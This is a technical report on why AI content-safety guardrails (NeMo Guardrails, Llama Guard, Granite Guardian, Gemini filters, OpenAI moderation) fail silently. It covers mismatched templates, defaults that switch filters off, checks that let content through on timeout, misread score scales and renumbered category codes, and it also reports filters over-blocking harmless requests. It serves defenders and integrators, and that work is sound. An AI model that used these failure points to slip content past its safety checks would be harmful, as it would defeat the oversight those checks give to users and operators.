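Issue 1299 in NeMo Guardrails' public bug tracker shows how hard it can be to tell whether a copied example is at fault. The user venki-lfc copied a configuration file from NVIDIA's getting-started page, downloaded a prompt file linked in the same documentation, and sent the chatbot the message "Hi". The chatbot's friendly reply broke off mid-word, followed by an error message that the content safety check on the output had blocked the content. According to venki-lfc, the same thing happened with every query, good or bad.

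The model had already started to answer, so any input check must have let the greeting through, and the fault was in the check of the reply. The two files may have been incompatible. NVIDIA's documentation requires a suitable prompt for each guard model, and the ready-made parser, which looks for a few fixed words, could misread an answer in a format it wasn't written to handle. The detector could also have been at fault.

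The maintainers labelled the issue "cannot reproduce" and "needs info", and the cause is not established. venki-lfc ticked a box to confirm having the latest version of the software but left the version number blank. Both links led to the "latest" edition of the documentation, which NVIDIA can change at any time, so a maintainer who followed them a few weeks later could have downloaded different files and seen a working chatbot.

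This case shows that a user can combine two official files, get a guardrail that is useless in practice and have no obvious way to tell why, although documentation drift has not been proven to be the cause. The failure was at least visible. If the same files had made the check approve everything, "Hi" would have received a normal reply.

### Prompt formats in guard models

The prompt file matters because a guard model's input must follow a set format, with fixed places for the instructions, harm categories and conversation, and special markers for the start and end of each turn. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a different template for each generation of Llama Guard. The first has the model assess the user or the agent "in the above conversation", while the Llama Guard 3 template has it assess only the last message from that role. The Llama Guard 4 template keeps this wording but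 uses different markers.

A developer who replaces Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4 and keeps the old template will send markers that the new format does not use. Most of the template is plain English, so the model will probably still answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the application will report no error. But the verdicts may be less accurate, and the category codes may have changed.

Meta specifies that when Llama Guard 2 judges a user's message, the prompt must not include the agent's reply. Mozilla.ai's page *llama guard* explains that when the developer supplies both, its any-guardrail framework moderates the reply in the context of the user's message. If Eastmere's developers copy a call with both texts and use it as their input check, they will get a verdict on the reply instead of the user's message.

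*Granite Guardian* (2024), the paper on IBM's guard models, gives every kind of check a primary role, the text the model focuses on. Checks of a user's prompt for harm or jailbreaks need nothing else, but the other four kinds also have a secondary role, the text the model reads alongside it. A check for whether an answer is grounded in a source uses the assistant's answer as the primary text and the source as the secondary text. A relevance check uses the user's question as the secondary text instead. An integrator who copies the relevance setup to test groundedness will get a clean verdict for an invented answer, as long as it addresses the question.

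Copied settings can narrow a check in the same way. An example in IBM's documentation sets `criteria_id` to `jailbreak`, which makes the model look for attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions. A developer who copies the example unchanged has a jailbreak detector and should not assume that it covers threats or harassment. Custom criteria can also reverse a check. According to Mozilla.ai's page *GraniteGuardian*, the model answers "yes" when a text meets the criterion, and the framework treats "yes" as a violation, so a developer who enters "the reply is polite" will block polite replies and let rude ones through.

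IBM Research's model card *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) warns that any departure from the prescribed use, including the template, may lead to unexpected and potentially unsafe outputs. The size of the effect is much harder to establish, because few studies have directly measured how guard models perform with the wrong template. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guardrails whose prompts include retrieved documents, used one shared prompt for all its models but gave Llama Guard 3 and 4 the special markers their model cards require, so it did not measure the effect of leaving them out.

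The nearest figure comes from toxicity tests by Ma and colleagues, where switching between two reasonable prompts changed a general-purpose model's accuracy by about ten percentage points. A guard model trained on one fixed format might lose more accuracy with a wrong template, or small differences might not affect it.

### Safe examples spread too

Copying spreads good code as readily as bad. Among the apps that Fischer and colleagues examined, 183,268 contained an insecure snippet for encrypted connections and only 441 contained a secure one. For hash functions, which programs use to verify data and passwords, 4,012 apps contained a secure snippet and only 14 contained an insecure one. The researchers suggest that the forum's users already knew which hash functions were sound. The developers who copied the hash snippets may have known no more about security than those who copied the connection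 snippets, but they had better code to copy.

Based on their experiment, Acar and colleagues want official documentation to include more secure, working examples that developers can paste directly, drawn from the problems people bring to forums. The experiment did not test such documentation, but it showed how many people give up when the safe source has no usable code.

Makers of guard models already offer something similar. Meta points developers to a helper function that builds the Llama Guard 2 prompt from the conversation and the categories. IBM's example uses a chat template in the same way, so the developer supplies only the messages and a criterion. Eastmere's developers could copy either example without copying the template, and a corrected template would reach them when they updated the package or model that contains it.

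## Default settings that are undocumented, changed or switched off

Anyone who copies an example also accepts a default for every setting the example leaves out. Google's *Safety settings*, the current guide to the content filters for its Gemini models, includes sample code that sets the hate speech filter to its strictest level. The code leaves out the filters for harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are Off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. If Eastmere's developers had built their chatbot on one of these models and copied the example, only the hate speech filter would be on.

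### How often people keep the defaults

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, measured how many settings people change. They obtained the configurations of every customer using one version of a commercial storage system, many thousands in all. Of its 412 settings, only 25 (6.1 per cent) had been changed from the default by a majority of customers, and 223 (54.1 per cent) had been changed by fewer than 1 per cent. In configuration files that users had posted online, the share of settings changed by a majority was 16.7 per cent for the Apache web server and 10.0 per cent for the MySQL database.

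Keeping a default is often the right choice, but it also accounts for many configuration errors. Xu and colleagues examined errors that users of these three systems, and of the data-processing system Hadoop, had reported to support staff or on forums. In 137 of the 332 errors with enough detail to judge (41 per cent), the user had wrongly kept a default. The share ranged from 17.5 per cent for Apache to 53.3 per cent for MySQL. In one Hadoop case, the default location for stored data was a folder for temporary files, so everything worked until the machines restarted and the data disappeared.

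Few of the settings at fault were ones that people rarely change. Xu and colleagues suggest that people tend to keep whatever works on the first run instead of examining each setting. But these errors had caused crashes, data loss or other trouble serious enough that somebody asked for help. A filter that is off causes no such trouble, so the 41 per cent figure is not an estimate for guardrails.

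For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) interviewed six system operators and then surveyed 221 about their own mistakes. Of those surveyed, 170 (76.9 per cent) admitted to making a security misconfiguration, and 68 (30.8 per cent) knew of at least one that had led to a security incident. When the researchers listed specific mistakes, the number who admitted to one rose to 196.

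The use of defaults was the most common of the six system-related causes that respondents had encountered, and poor vendor documentation came fourth. Interviewees had seldom mentioned defaults, which the researchers suggest may be because operators see relying on them as a personal failure. One interviewee, who led a team of database administrators, said that getting a new system working "is usually more important than figuring out which switches are there". The respondents were volunteers, and nearly half worked in Germany. The category "defaults" also probably includes default passwords, which are a different problem from a filter that starts switched off.

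Misconfiguration has also risen in the best-known ranking of software security risks, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, from fifth in 2021 to second in 2025. OWASP, the software security organisation that publishes the ranking, attributes the rise to more of an application's behaviour depending on configuration. It drew on tests of more than 2.8 million applications and found at least one of 16 misconfiguration weaknesses in 3.00 per cent of those tested. Invicti, a security company, quotes OWASP as having found some form of misconfiguration in 100 per cent. The two figures must count different things, and neither measures guardrails. The ranking doesn't follow prevalence alone, since encryption faults were slightly more common, at 3.80 per cent, but came fourth.

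### How Gemini's filters came to be off by default

In July 2024, Google offered four adjustable filters for Gemini: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. By default, each filter blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm might be. Google's sample code at the time set two of the filters and left the other two at this default. Setting only some of the filters was therefore fairly safe in 2024, but today it leaves the rest off.

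Google made the change with a set of new models on 24 September 2024. It announced that the filters "will not be applied by default" to these models so that developers could choose the configuration that suited them, according to a quotation in the forum thread *Has anyone tried Gemini 1.5 pro 002 yet?*. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, called it "a welcome change".

More than a year later, in November 2025, Google gave two different defaults on the same page. In one paragraph, unchanged since July 2024, it still told developers that the filters blocked medium-probability content by default. Further down, after a table of settings, it gave the default as "Block none" for "all newer stable GA models" (GA means generally available) and medium for all others, with a separate rule for election-related content. The earlier paragraph is a clear case of documentation drift, because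 a developer who read no further would have believed that the filters were on. Even after reading the whole page, developers still had to work out which models counted as newer.

By October 2026, Google had removed the contradiction. The current page gives the default as Off for Gemini 2.5 and later, and no longer gives one for older models. Google still tells developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently requires it. It gave nearly the same advice in 2024, explaining that the baseline suited most uses, but the baseline no longer includes any of the adjustable filters.

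If Eastmere's developers had followed this advice in 2024, left the filters at their defaults, and later changed one line of code to move to a newer model, their chatbot would have lost all its adjustable filters without an error message. Google applied the new default only to new models, so a chatbot that stayed on its old model kept its filters.

Developers who write out every setting avoid this problem, but the detector behind the setting can still change. On a Google Cloud forum, ChrisMICDUP described using the same code to send two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro a message containing two strong swear words and a threat to kill. Version 001 stopped and rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content, while version 002 rated it low or negligible in every category. A reply explained that the filters have no separate version numbers, so Google may update them whenever it releases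 a new model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* confirms this and adds that Google does not update the filter for a model it has already released. Developers can therefore keep the same filter by pinning the model version, for as long as Google offers that model.

### Guides that kept the old default

Developers may learn about Gemini's filters from several other guides. Google has separate ones for Google Cloud and for Firebase, its platform for building apps. The main Firebase site now has Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, while an older copy of the guide, *Understand and use safety settings*, was on a different Google hosting address. Another guide is on Mintlify, a non-Google documentation platform, and has no named publisher. The Neural Base's *Safety block* is a third-party tutorial. The dates below are those of stored copies, so publishers may have corrected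 the pages since.

| Date of copy | Guide | Default for an unset category |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google, older Firebase guide | Blocks medium and above |
| April 2026 | Guide hosted on Mintlify | Blocks medium and above |
| June 2026 | The Neural Base | Blocks medium and above |
| July 2026 | Google Cloud | Off from Gemini 2.5 Flash in one place, medium and above in another |
| October 2026 | Google, current Firebase guide | Not given |

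The older Firebase guide was still right for some models in May 2025, but it made no exception for the newer ones. The guide on Mintlify is wrong, because its examples use Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which the default is Off.

The Neural Base's advice could do the most harm to a project like Eastmere's. It tells readers building a consumer chatbot with no special requirements to skip the lesson, because the medium default is appropriate. A developer who follows this advice with a current model won't configure any filters, so the chatbot will run without the adjustable ones.

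Google Cloud's guide contradicts itself about the default, much as Google's main page did in 2025. Its list of settings gives Off as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but its instructions for sending requests directly over the web mark medium and above as "(default)". Those instructions also omit Off from the permitted values, although the sample request just below uses Off for one category.

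The current Firebase guide avoids misstating the default by not giving one. It tells developers to set a threshold for each category they want to control, which is sound advice, but a reader could easily assume that the other categories have a moderate setting. The default is Off for every model the guide lists as supported, since all of them are Gemini 2.5 or later.

Asking on a forum may not help much. When NeonByteNomad asked on Google's developer forum what the default values were, the reply was a link to the safety settings page. A link always leads to the latest version, but in November 2025 that page gave two different answers.

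### Off and BLOCK_NONE

Google's `BLOCK_NONE` and `OFF` settings both let all content through. With `BLOCK_NONE`, the filter still rates the content and returns the ratings to the application, whereas with `OFF` it does not run and returns no ratings. In the current Firebase guide, which explains the difference most clearly, Google recommends `BLOCK_NONE` to developers who want to apply their own moderation rules.

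Suppose Eastmere's developers choose `BLOCK_NONE` and write a rule that withholds any reply with a high harassment rating. A year later, a colleague tidying the code deletes the setting because Gemini blocks nothing by default. The colleague does not know that the default, Off, also removes the ratings. If the rule checks each rating in turn, it now has none to check and never withholds a reply.

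The same thing could have happened without anyone at Eastmere editing the code. In November 2025, Google listed the default for newer stable models as "Block none", and by July 2026 Google Cloud listed it as Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. It is unclear whether Google changed any model's behaviour or only described it more accurately. Either way, a developer who relied on the 2025 description and expected ratings from an unset category would not get them.

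The difference between `OFF` and `BLOCK_NONE` is not obvious from their names. A third value, `HARM_BLOCK_THRESHOLD_UNSPECIFIED`, tells Gemini to "block using the default threshold", which on current models means not to block. Google Cloud restricts `BLOCK_NONE` for stable models, so some customers can't use it, whereas anyone can get `OFF` by setting nothing. In October 2026, Google's main page did not list "Block none", although the Firebase guide recommended it that month. A thread on Google's forum asking how the two settings differ was last active in January 2026 and was listed with no replies.

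### Google's reason for leaving the filters off

Google's stated reason for the current default is "the model's inherent safety". If a model has been trained to avoid hateful or dangerous replies, an extra filter will have few to stop and may mostly block harmless ones. Google also keeps some protections that developers cannot disable, but its descriptions of them vary. The main page gives child safety as an example, Google Cloud's guide lists child sexual abuse material and personal information, and the Firebase guide adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. None mentions harassment, hate speech or sexual content involving adults. A developer who keeps the default settings depends on the model's training to prevent those.

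Google's own documentation gives reasons not to depend entirely on the model's training. Google Cloud's guide warns that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when users explicitly ask for them. Elsewhere, Google Cloud describes the content filters as working independently of the model, as part of a layered defence against jailbreak attempts. When a jailbreak succeeds, the model's training has failed, so it can't justify going without a filter. Google's argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary users than for hostile ones.

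Google Cloud's sample code sets all four filters to their strictest level, then instructs the model to "be as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample result for Python, the harassment filter gives the reply a probability score of 0.716 and blocks it. The model had evidently followed the instruction to be mean, and with the filter off the user would have seen the reply. But the universe was the only target, so many developers would call this block a mistake. In the sample result for Go, with the same prompt and settings, the score is 0.0003 and the reply gets through. Google does not explain the difference, which could come from different models or different replies.

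In the thread *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, a developer complained that users were creating borderline explicit images despite strict settings. If the report is accurate, neither the model's training nor the filter was enough to prevent this. It is only one complaint, though, and Google's guide includes no figures on how often current models produce harmful replies with and without the filters, so integrators can't tell how much protection they give up by accepting the default.

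### Defaults when a check takes too long

A guardrail can also be on and still let unchecked content through. In *Moderations guardrails*, a guide from the AI platform company DataRobot, each check has ten seconds to finish. If it takes longer, the `timeout_action` setting either lets the content through (`score`, the default) or blocks it (`block`). DataRobot documents this clearly, but the behavior isn't obvious from the name `score`, since a check that times out produces no score. The guide's full example extends the wait to 15 seconds but keeps `score`, so a developer who copies it also gets a guardrail that lets content through when a check times out.

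CWE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers products whose design makes them fall back to a less secure state than necessary when something goes wrong. According to the entry, this gives administrators a false sense of security, and the usual motive is to keep the product working and so reduce support costs. OWASP's 2025 ranking includes failing open in a new category for mishandled errors, which ranks tenth.

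Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a month, each with one check, and 0.2 per cent of the checks time out. DataRobot's default would let those 2,000 messages through unchecked. If 0.5 per cent of all messages are harmful and the timeouts occur at random, about ten of the 2,000 are harmful. A detector that misses 40 per cent of harmful messages would have caught six of those ten, so the timeouts add only about six to the roughly 2,000 harmful messages it would miss anyway. Failing closed would stop the ten harmful messages but also 1,990 harmless ones.

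On these numbers, failing open is a reasonable choice if timeouts are random, but a much worse one if they are not. If the detector is down for one day in the month, about 33,000 messages pass unchecked, including about 100 harmful ones that it would have caught. Failing closed would make the chatbot unusable for that day, but people would notice the outage. An attacker might also discover that very long messages take more than ten seconds to check, and then the average timeout rate would be a poor measure of the risk. DataRobot's results include the time each check took, so developers can look for checks that reached the time limit.

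DataRobot has another default of this kind. Each check can have an `intervention` block, which contains the threshold and the action to take. If the developer leaves it out, the check still measures the content but never blocks anything. Omissions have different effects in different tools:

| Tool | What the integrator leaves out | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and later (Google) | A filter category | The filter is off |
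| DataRobot | `timeout_action` | Content passes if the check exceeds its time limit |
| DataRobot | `intervention` | The check measures content but blocks nothing |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | `$check_facts` | The fact check does not run |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | The fact-checking prompt | The configuration fails to load |

Only the last of these omissions stops the developer straight away. With the other four, the application still runs normally, and each has legitimate uses. For instance, a team may want to measure content for a month before blocking any, or check only the answers that need it.

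### The case for strict defaults and the case for permissive ones

The main argument for strict defaults is that many people will keep them. If most integrators never change a setting, the maker's choice determines how well most applications are protected. Dietrich and colleagues recommend that software be "secure by default" for this kind of reason.

Integrators can also notice and correct a default that is too strict more easily than one that is too permissive, because people complain about blocked messages but seldom about harmful ones that get through.

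The argument for permissive defaults starts from the harm done by over-blocking. Briefly's *Google Gemini update breaks content filters* summarises a report about Jack Darcy, a developer whose apps help survivors of sexual assault turn their experiences into structured reports. According to the summary, an update to Gemini caused it to block this material despite the adjustable settings. The account is second-hand, but the problem is easy to understand because a survivor's statement and abusive writing can share many words.

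Smaller mistakes can also turn people against filtering. In the forum thread *Really who created these safety filters*, a user recalled early chatbots blocking a question about how wide to stand for squats, and said this left them with a lasting "deep aversion" to any filtering by AI.

A filter's value also depends on what the model would do without it. Eastmere's imaginary filter blocks about 100 harmless messages a week and 30 harmful ones. If the model would have answered all 30 badly, the filter blocks about three harmless messages for each bad reply it prevents. If the model would have handled 27 of the 30 safely, the filter prevents only three bad replies and blocks about 33 harmless messages for each. A council that serves vulnerable residents might accept even that ratio, but a studio that uses Gemini to write dialogue for a violent video game, which is Google's own example of a use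 that may need looser settings, almost certainly would not. As models get better at refusing harmful requests, the case for a strict default for ordinary users gets weaker, though it remains strong wherever attackers can get past the model's training.

How much a strict default protects also depends on what integrators do when it annoys them, which none of the research above measured. They might lower the setting one step or turn everything off. The guide on Mintlify provides code that sets all four categories to `BLOCK_NONE`, with a warning to use it only in controlled environments, and developers under pressure often copy the code and ignore the warning. If most of them do this, a strict default protects fewer applications than it seems to. Still, a developer who turns off the filters this way leaves four lines of code that a colleague can see and question, whereas filters that are off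 by default leave nothing in the code to notice, and quite possibly nobody chose to have them off.

A maker can also set no default and require the integrator to supply a value. DataRobot already requires a name, a type and a stage for every check, but not an `intervention`. It could require that too. Developers who only wanted to measure content would only have to add a few lines setting the action to `report`, which has the same effect as leaving the block out. Those who had forgotten the block would get an error, though some would then copy whatever threshold the example contained.

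## What safety scores and labels mean, and how they are misread

What a threshold means depends on the score it is applied to, and the same score can mean different things in two tools or in two versions of one tool. Many detectors return scores that are not probabilities, but developers who set a threshold at 0.5 often assume that they are, and that anything above 0.5 is therefore more likely harmful than not.

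### Confidence, probability, severity and rank

Suppose a detector gives the Eastmere tenant's message about the landlord a score of 0.62 for violence. What that means depends on the kind of score:

| Kind of score | What 0.62 means |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The model leans towards "violent", by an amount that is hard to interpret from outside |
| Calibrated probability | About 62 per cent of messages with this score are violent |
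| Severity | The violence is fairly serious on the maker's scale |
| Rank | The message is a stronger candidate for "violent" than one scored 0.61 |

Confidence is the easiest of these to produce. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to get it from a guard model. The model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each word it might write next. The researchers take the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" and rescale them:

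`p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))`

The scores for "safe" and "unsafe" then add up to 1, as probabilities must, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the model is right.

Severity measures how bad the content is, regardless of how sure the detector is. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to return a severity from 0 to 100, and suggests a threshold of 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. A developer who raises the threshold on a probability score to let mild content through may let through worse content instead. An obvious insult can have a probability of 0.99 and a veiled death threat one of 0.55, so a higher threshold lets the threat through first.

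Ding and colleagues tested existing guards on 4,000 items with severity labels, choosing a new threshold for each open guard at each level of strictness. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flags. For user prompts, the F1 of Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, was 19.2 per cent lower under the loose rule than under the strict one. Part of this drop occurs because half the test items count as harmful under the strict rule but only a quarter do under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. For example, a guard that catches 90 per cent of harmful items and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.90 in the strict test and 0.82 in the loose one. The rest of the drop is consistent with the problem of the insult and the threat.

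Some vendors use the same range for two kinds of score. Sightengine's *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean?* defines the company's image score as the model's confidence, and its text score as the likelihood that someone would find the text problematic. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but a developer who uses the same threshold for both is setting a different policy for each.

The word "calibrated" is ambiguous. Ding and colleagues call their severity scores calibrated because they adjusted the scores in the training data to agree with existing safe-or-unsafe labels. A severity of 80 from their guard does not mean that 80 per cent of such items are harmful.

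### Expected calibration error

For a probability, researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the detector's decisions into *M* bins by confidence, for example 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of decisions that were right:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of items in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of items, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in each bin. Suppose a detector's decisions fall into two bins. The first holds 900 decisions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90 per cent of them are right. The second holds 100 decisions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 70 per cent of them are right. The detector's ECE is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.055.

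In this version, a harm score of 0.1 counts as a confidence of 0.9 in "safe". *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) instead compares the harm score itself with the share of items that are harmful. The two versions can give different results for the same detector. For example, half of a detector's scores might be 0.1, with 20 per cent of those items harmful, and the other half 0.9, with all of those items harmful. The scores are 0.1 too low in both groups, so the ECE is 0.1 in the paper's version. In the first version, every decision has a confidence of 0.9 and 90 per cent of the decisions are right, so the ECE is 0. A model card that gives an ECE should therefore also give the formula.

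A detector can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 0.5 per cent of Eastmere's messages are harmful, a program that returns 0.005 for every message is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a threat the same score as a parking question. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found a less extreme case among general-purpose language models working as moderators. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (0.127) but missed 54 per cent of harmful content. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE (0.168) and missed only 7.5 per cent, though it also flagged 27 per cent of benign content.

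All six general-purpose models in Hu's main tests were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides each model's logits by a single number chosen on labelled data. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision or the order of the confidences. The models are small and old by today's standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Still, errors in the scale of the scores are much easier to fix than errors in their order.

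Calibration also depends on how much of the content is harmful. About half of Hu's test items are. If a score of 0.8 is calibrated on such a set, harmful items are four times as likely to receive it as harmless ones. If that also holds at Eastmere, where harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, the probability that a message scored 0.8 is harmful is 4 / (4 + 199), or about 2 per cent. A maker who calls a score calibrated therefore needs to state which data it was calibrated on.

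### Probability and severity in Google's filters

The main thresholds for Gemini's filters have the same names, apart from capitalization, in Google's developer API and on Google Cloud, but they work differently.

Google's developer API blocks content based on its probability of being unsafe, not its severity. Google's guide illustrates the difference with two sentences, one about a robot punching someone and one about a robot slashing someone. The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, although many readers would consider the second more severe.

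Google Cloud gives each reply a probability score and a severity score in every category. Its default method is called `SEVERITY` but uses both. With the threshold `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE`, it blocks a reply if either rating is low or higher. One of Google Cloud's sample results rates hate speech as negligible in probability (0.110) and low in severity (0.285). At this threshold, the default method would block that reply for hate speech, while a filter that uses only probability would let it through.

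Because either rating is enough to block a reply, the default method blocks everything that the probability method blocks, and more. So a team that moves from Google Cloud to the developer API and keeps the same threshold names will have a weaker filter. Google Cloud's web console also uses only probability, so developers who test thresholds there and then deploy through the Cloud API may see more blocked replies than they expected.

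In Google Cloud's guide, the instructions for direct web requests describe the threshold as based on probability, although the default method also uses severity. The guide also states that scores are rounded to one decimal place, but its samples show values such as 0.11027937.

The guide also doesn't give the boundaries between negligible, low, medium and high. In its samples, a probability score of 0.229 is rated negligible and one of 0.716 is rated medium, but a severity score of 0.308 is also rated medium. Developers who turn off automatic blocking and use their own severity cutoff of 0.5 would let through the sample reply about dangerous content, whose severity score of 0.434 is rated medium.

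### OpenAI's changing description of its scores

OpenAI's documentation once described its moderation scores as raw scores denoting the model's confidence and warned that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's forum, quotes the passage. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model's scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates its policies. OpenAI's current guide calls each score the model's confidence but does not repeat the old warning or mention probability.

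Liu, Huang and colleagues left hosted moderation services out of their 2024 study because they did not think the services' scores could be read directly as probabilities.

OpenAI's advice about thresholds has also changed. In the forum post that launched the new model, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI said old thresholds "should work very similarly" on future models because the scores were now calibrated. In its current guide, it warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. Both statements can be true, since the first describes an aim and the second a precaution, but a developer who read only the launch post might not plan to check thresholds after an upgrade.

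Thresholds did not carry over from the old model to the new one. A contributor to the same thread scored one text with both models. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the score for graphic violence fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A threshold of 0.4 for graphic violence would have triggered a block with the old model but not with the new one. The contributor also found that a request that named no model still returned scores on the old scale, although OpenAI's reference listed the new model as the default.

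OpenAI's verdicts can be just as confusing. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that the service had flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. In the sample result in OpenAI's guide, a score of 0.377 for graphic violence was not flagged. Unless OpenAI changed its thresholds between the two results, the threshold for violence is lower than the one for graphic violence, so they cannot both be 0.5.

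The user wondered whether to allow images that the service had flagged with scores below 0.5. This would treat 0.5 as the point where harm becomes likely, but OpenAI has not said that its verdicts work that way. The user also considered zero tolerance for harassment and for sexual content involving minors. But both categories apply only to text, so their scores were 0, and a zero-tolerance rule would never block an image sent without text.

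*OpenAI Moderation*, Mozilla.ai's page on its connection to the service, calls the scores calibrated probabilities, a stronger claim than OpenAI's current guide makes. The page doesn't limit that description to the newer models, though it also lists an older text-only model as supported. Mozilla.ai's framework adds a threshold, 0.5 by default, and rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would therefore not have let through the image that OpenAI flagged at 0.35.

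The framework's overall score is the highest category score, not the probability that the content is harmful in some way. If three categories each have a probability of 0.4, the overall score is 0.4, but the probability that at least one of them applies could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.

### A new scale with the same ranking

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This measures how well the model ranks content and depends only on the order of the scores. The document has no calibration figures, so developers cannot use it to check whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent probability.

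A made-up upgrade shows why the order alone is not enough. Suppose a new model returns the square of the old model's score:

| Old score | New score | Blocked at 0.5 before | Blocked at 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | No | No |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | Yes | No |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | Yes | Yes |

Squaring scores between 0 and 1 doesn't change their order, so every ranking measure stays the same, and the maker could truthfully announce that the new model separates harmful from harmless content as well as before. But content now needs an old score of √0.5, or about 0.71, to reach a threshold of 0.5, so everything that used to score between 0.5 and 0.71 gets through. An integrator who knew about the change could restore the old behaviour by setting the threshold to 0.25.

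### Several labels that share one total

A detector with several harm labels usually computes a logit for each and converts the logits to scores between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts each logit *z* separately. The softmax function divides each eᶻ by the sum of eᶻ over all the labels, so the scores add up to 1. Softmax suits labels that exclude each other, such as "safe" and "unsafe", while sigmoid suits labels that can apply together, such as "threat" and "insult".

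Consider a detector with six harm labels and a message with logits of 3, 3, 3, −3, −3 and −3. Sigmoid gives each of the first three labels a score of 0.95. Softmax gives them 0.33 each, so a threshold of 0.5 misses all three. In general, no more than one label can exceed 0.5 under softmax, and the scores fall as the number of harms rises:

| Labels with a logit of 3 (the rest −3) | Sigmoid score of each | Softmax score of each |
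|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

If Eastmere's developers tested the detector with a message that was only a threat, the detector would catch it. But it would miss a message that was both a threat and an insult.

Softmax can also cause false alarms. If a harmless message has one logit of −2 and five of −6, sigmoid gives the highest-scoring label 0.12, but softmax gives it 0.92 because softmax scores must sum to 1 across the labels.

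Many integrators never choose between sigmoid and softmax. In version 4 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, the ready-made text classifier applies sigmoid by default if a model has one label. If a model has several, it applies softmax unless the model's configuration file declares the task to be multi-label, in which case it applies sigmoid. If the maker of a multi-label model left out that entry, the classifier applies softmax without an error message. Setting the option `function_to_apply` to `sigmoid` avoids the problem.

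### Category codes that change their meaning

When Llama Guard finds content unsafe, it also returns a code for the type of harm. Meta's model cards for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 define S1 to S4 in the same way. In the third version, however, Meta inserted defamation as S5, which moved all the later categories down by one:

| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Specialised advice | Defamation |
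| S6 | Privacy | Specialised advice |
| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | Suicide and self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Suicide and self-harm |
| S12 | Not used | Sexual content |

Suppose Eastmere's chatbot responds to S10 with a crisis line number and to S11 with a notice that it does not discuss sexual matters. After an upgrade to Llama Guard 3, a resident who writes about suicide would get the notice about sexual matters, and one who writes something hateful would get the crisis line number, even though the detector would have classified both messages correctly. Using the new model's built-in template is otherwise the safest way to get the prompt right, but it would not prevent this error because the template includes the new list of codes.

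Meta changed the labels of Prompt Guard, its small classifier for attacks on a chatbot's instructions. The first version has the labels benign, injection and jailbreak, while Prompt Guard 2 has only benign and malicious. When a developer installs the new version, code that reads the third score will stop with an error, but code that blocks a message only if the label is "JAILBREAK" will keep running and never block anything.

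Smaller differences in spelling can have the same effect. According to the contributor who compared OpenAI's two models, OpenAI's Python library returned most two-part category names with both a slash and an underscore, such as `harassment/threatening` and `harassment_threatening`. For the category of violent illicit content, which was new at the time, it returned only `illicit_violent`. A program that looked up the names with a slash and treated a missing name as "not flagged" would have skipped that category.

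### Thresholds moved to new data

A threshold can also stop working because the content changes, even if the detector, scale and labels stay the same. Weng and colleagues tested this with seven models that classify images, some with accompanying text, as safe or unsafe. On the training part of one benchmark, they set each threshold so that the model would wrongly flag at most 5 per cent of safe items. On new items from the same benchmark, the average false-alarm rate was 5.4 to 6.0 per cent, depending on how they produced the score. On a different benchmark, it was 16.2 to 17.4 per cent.

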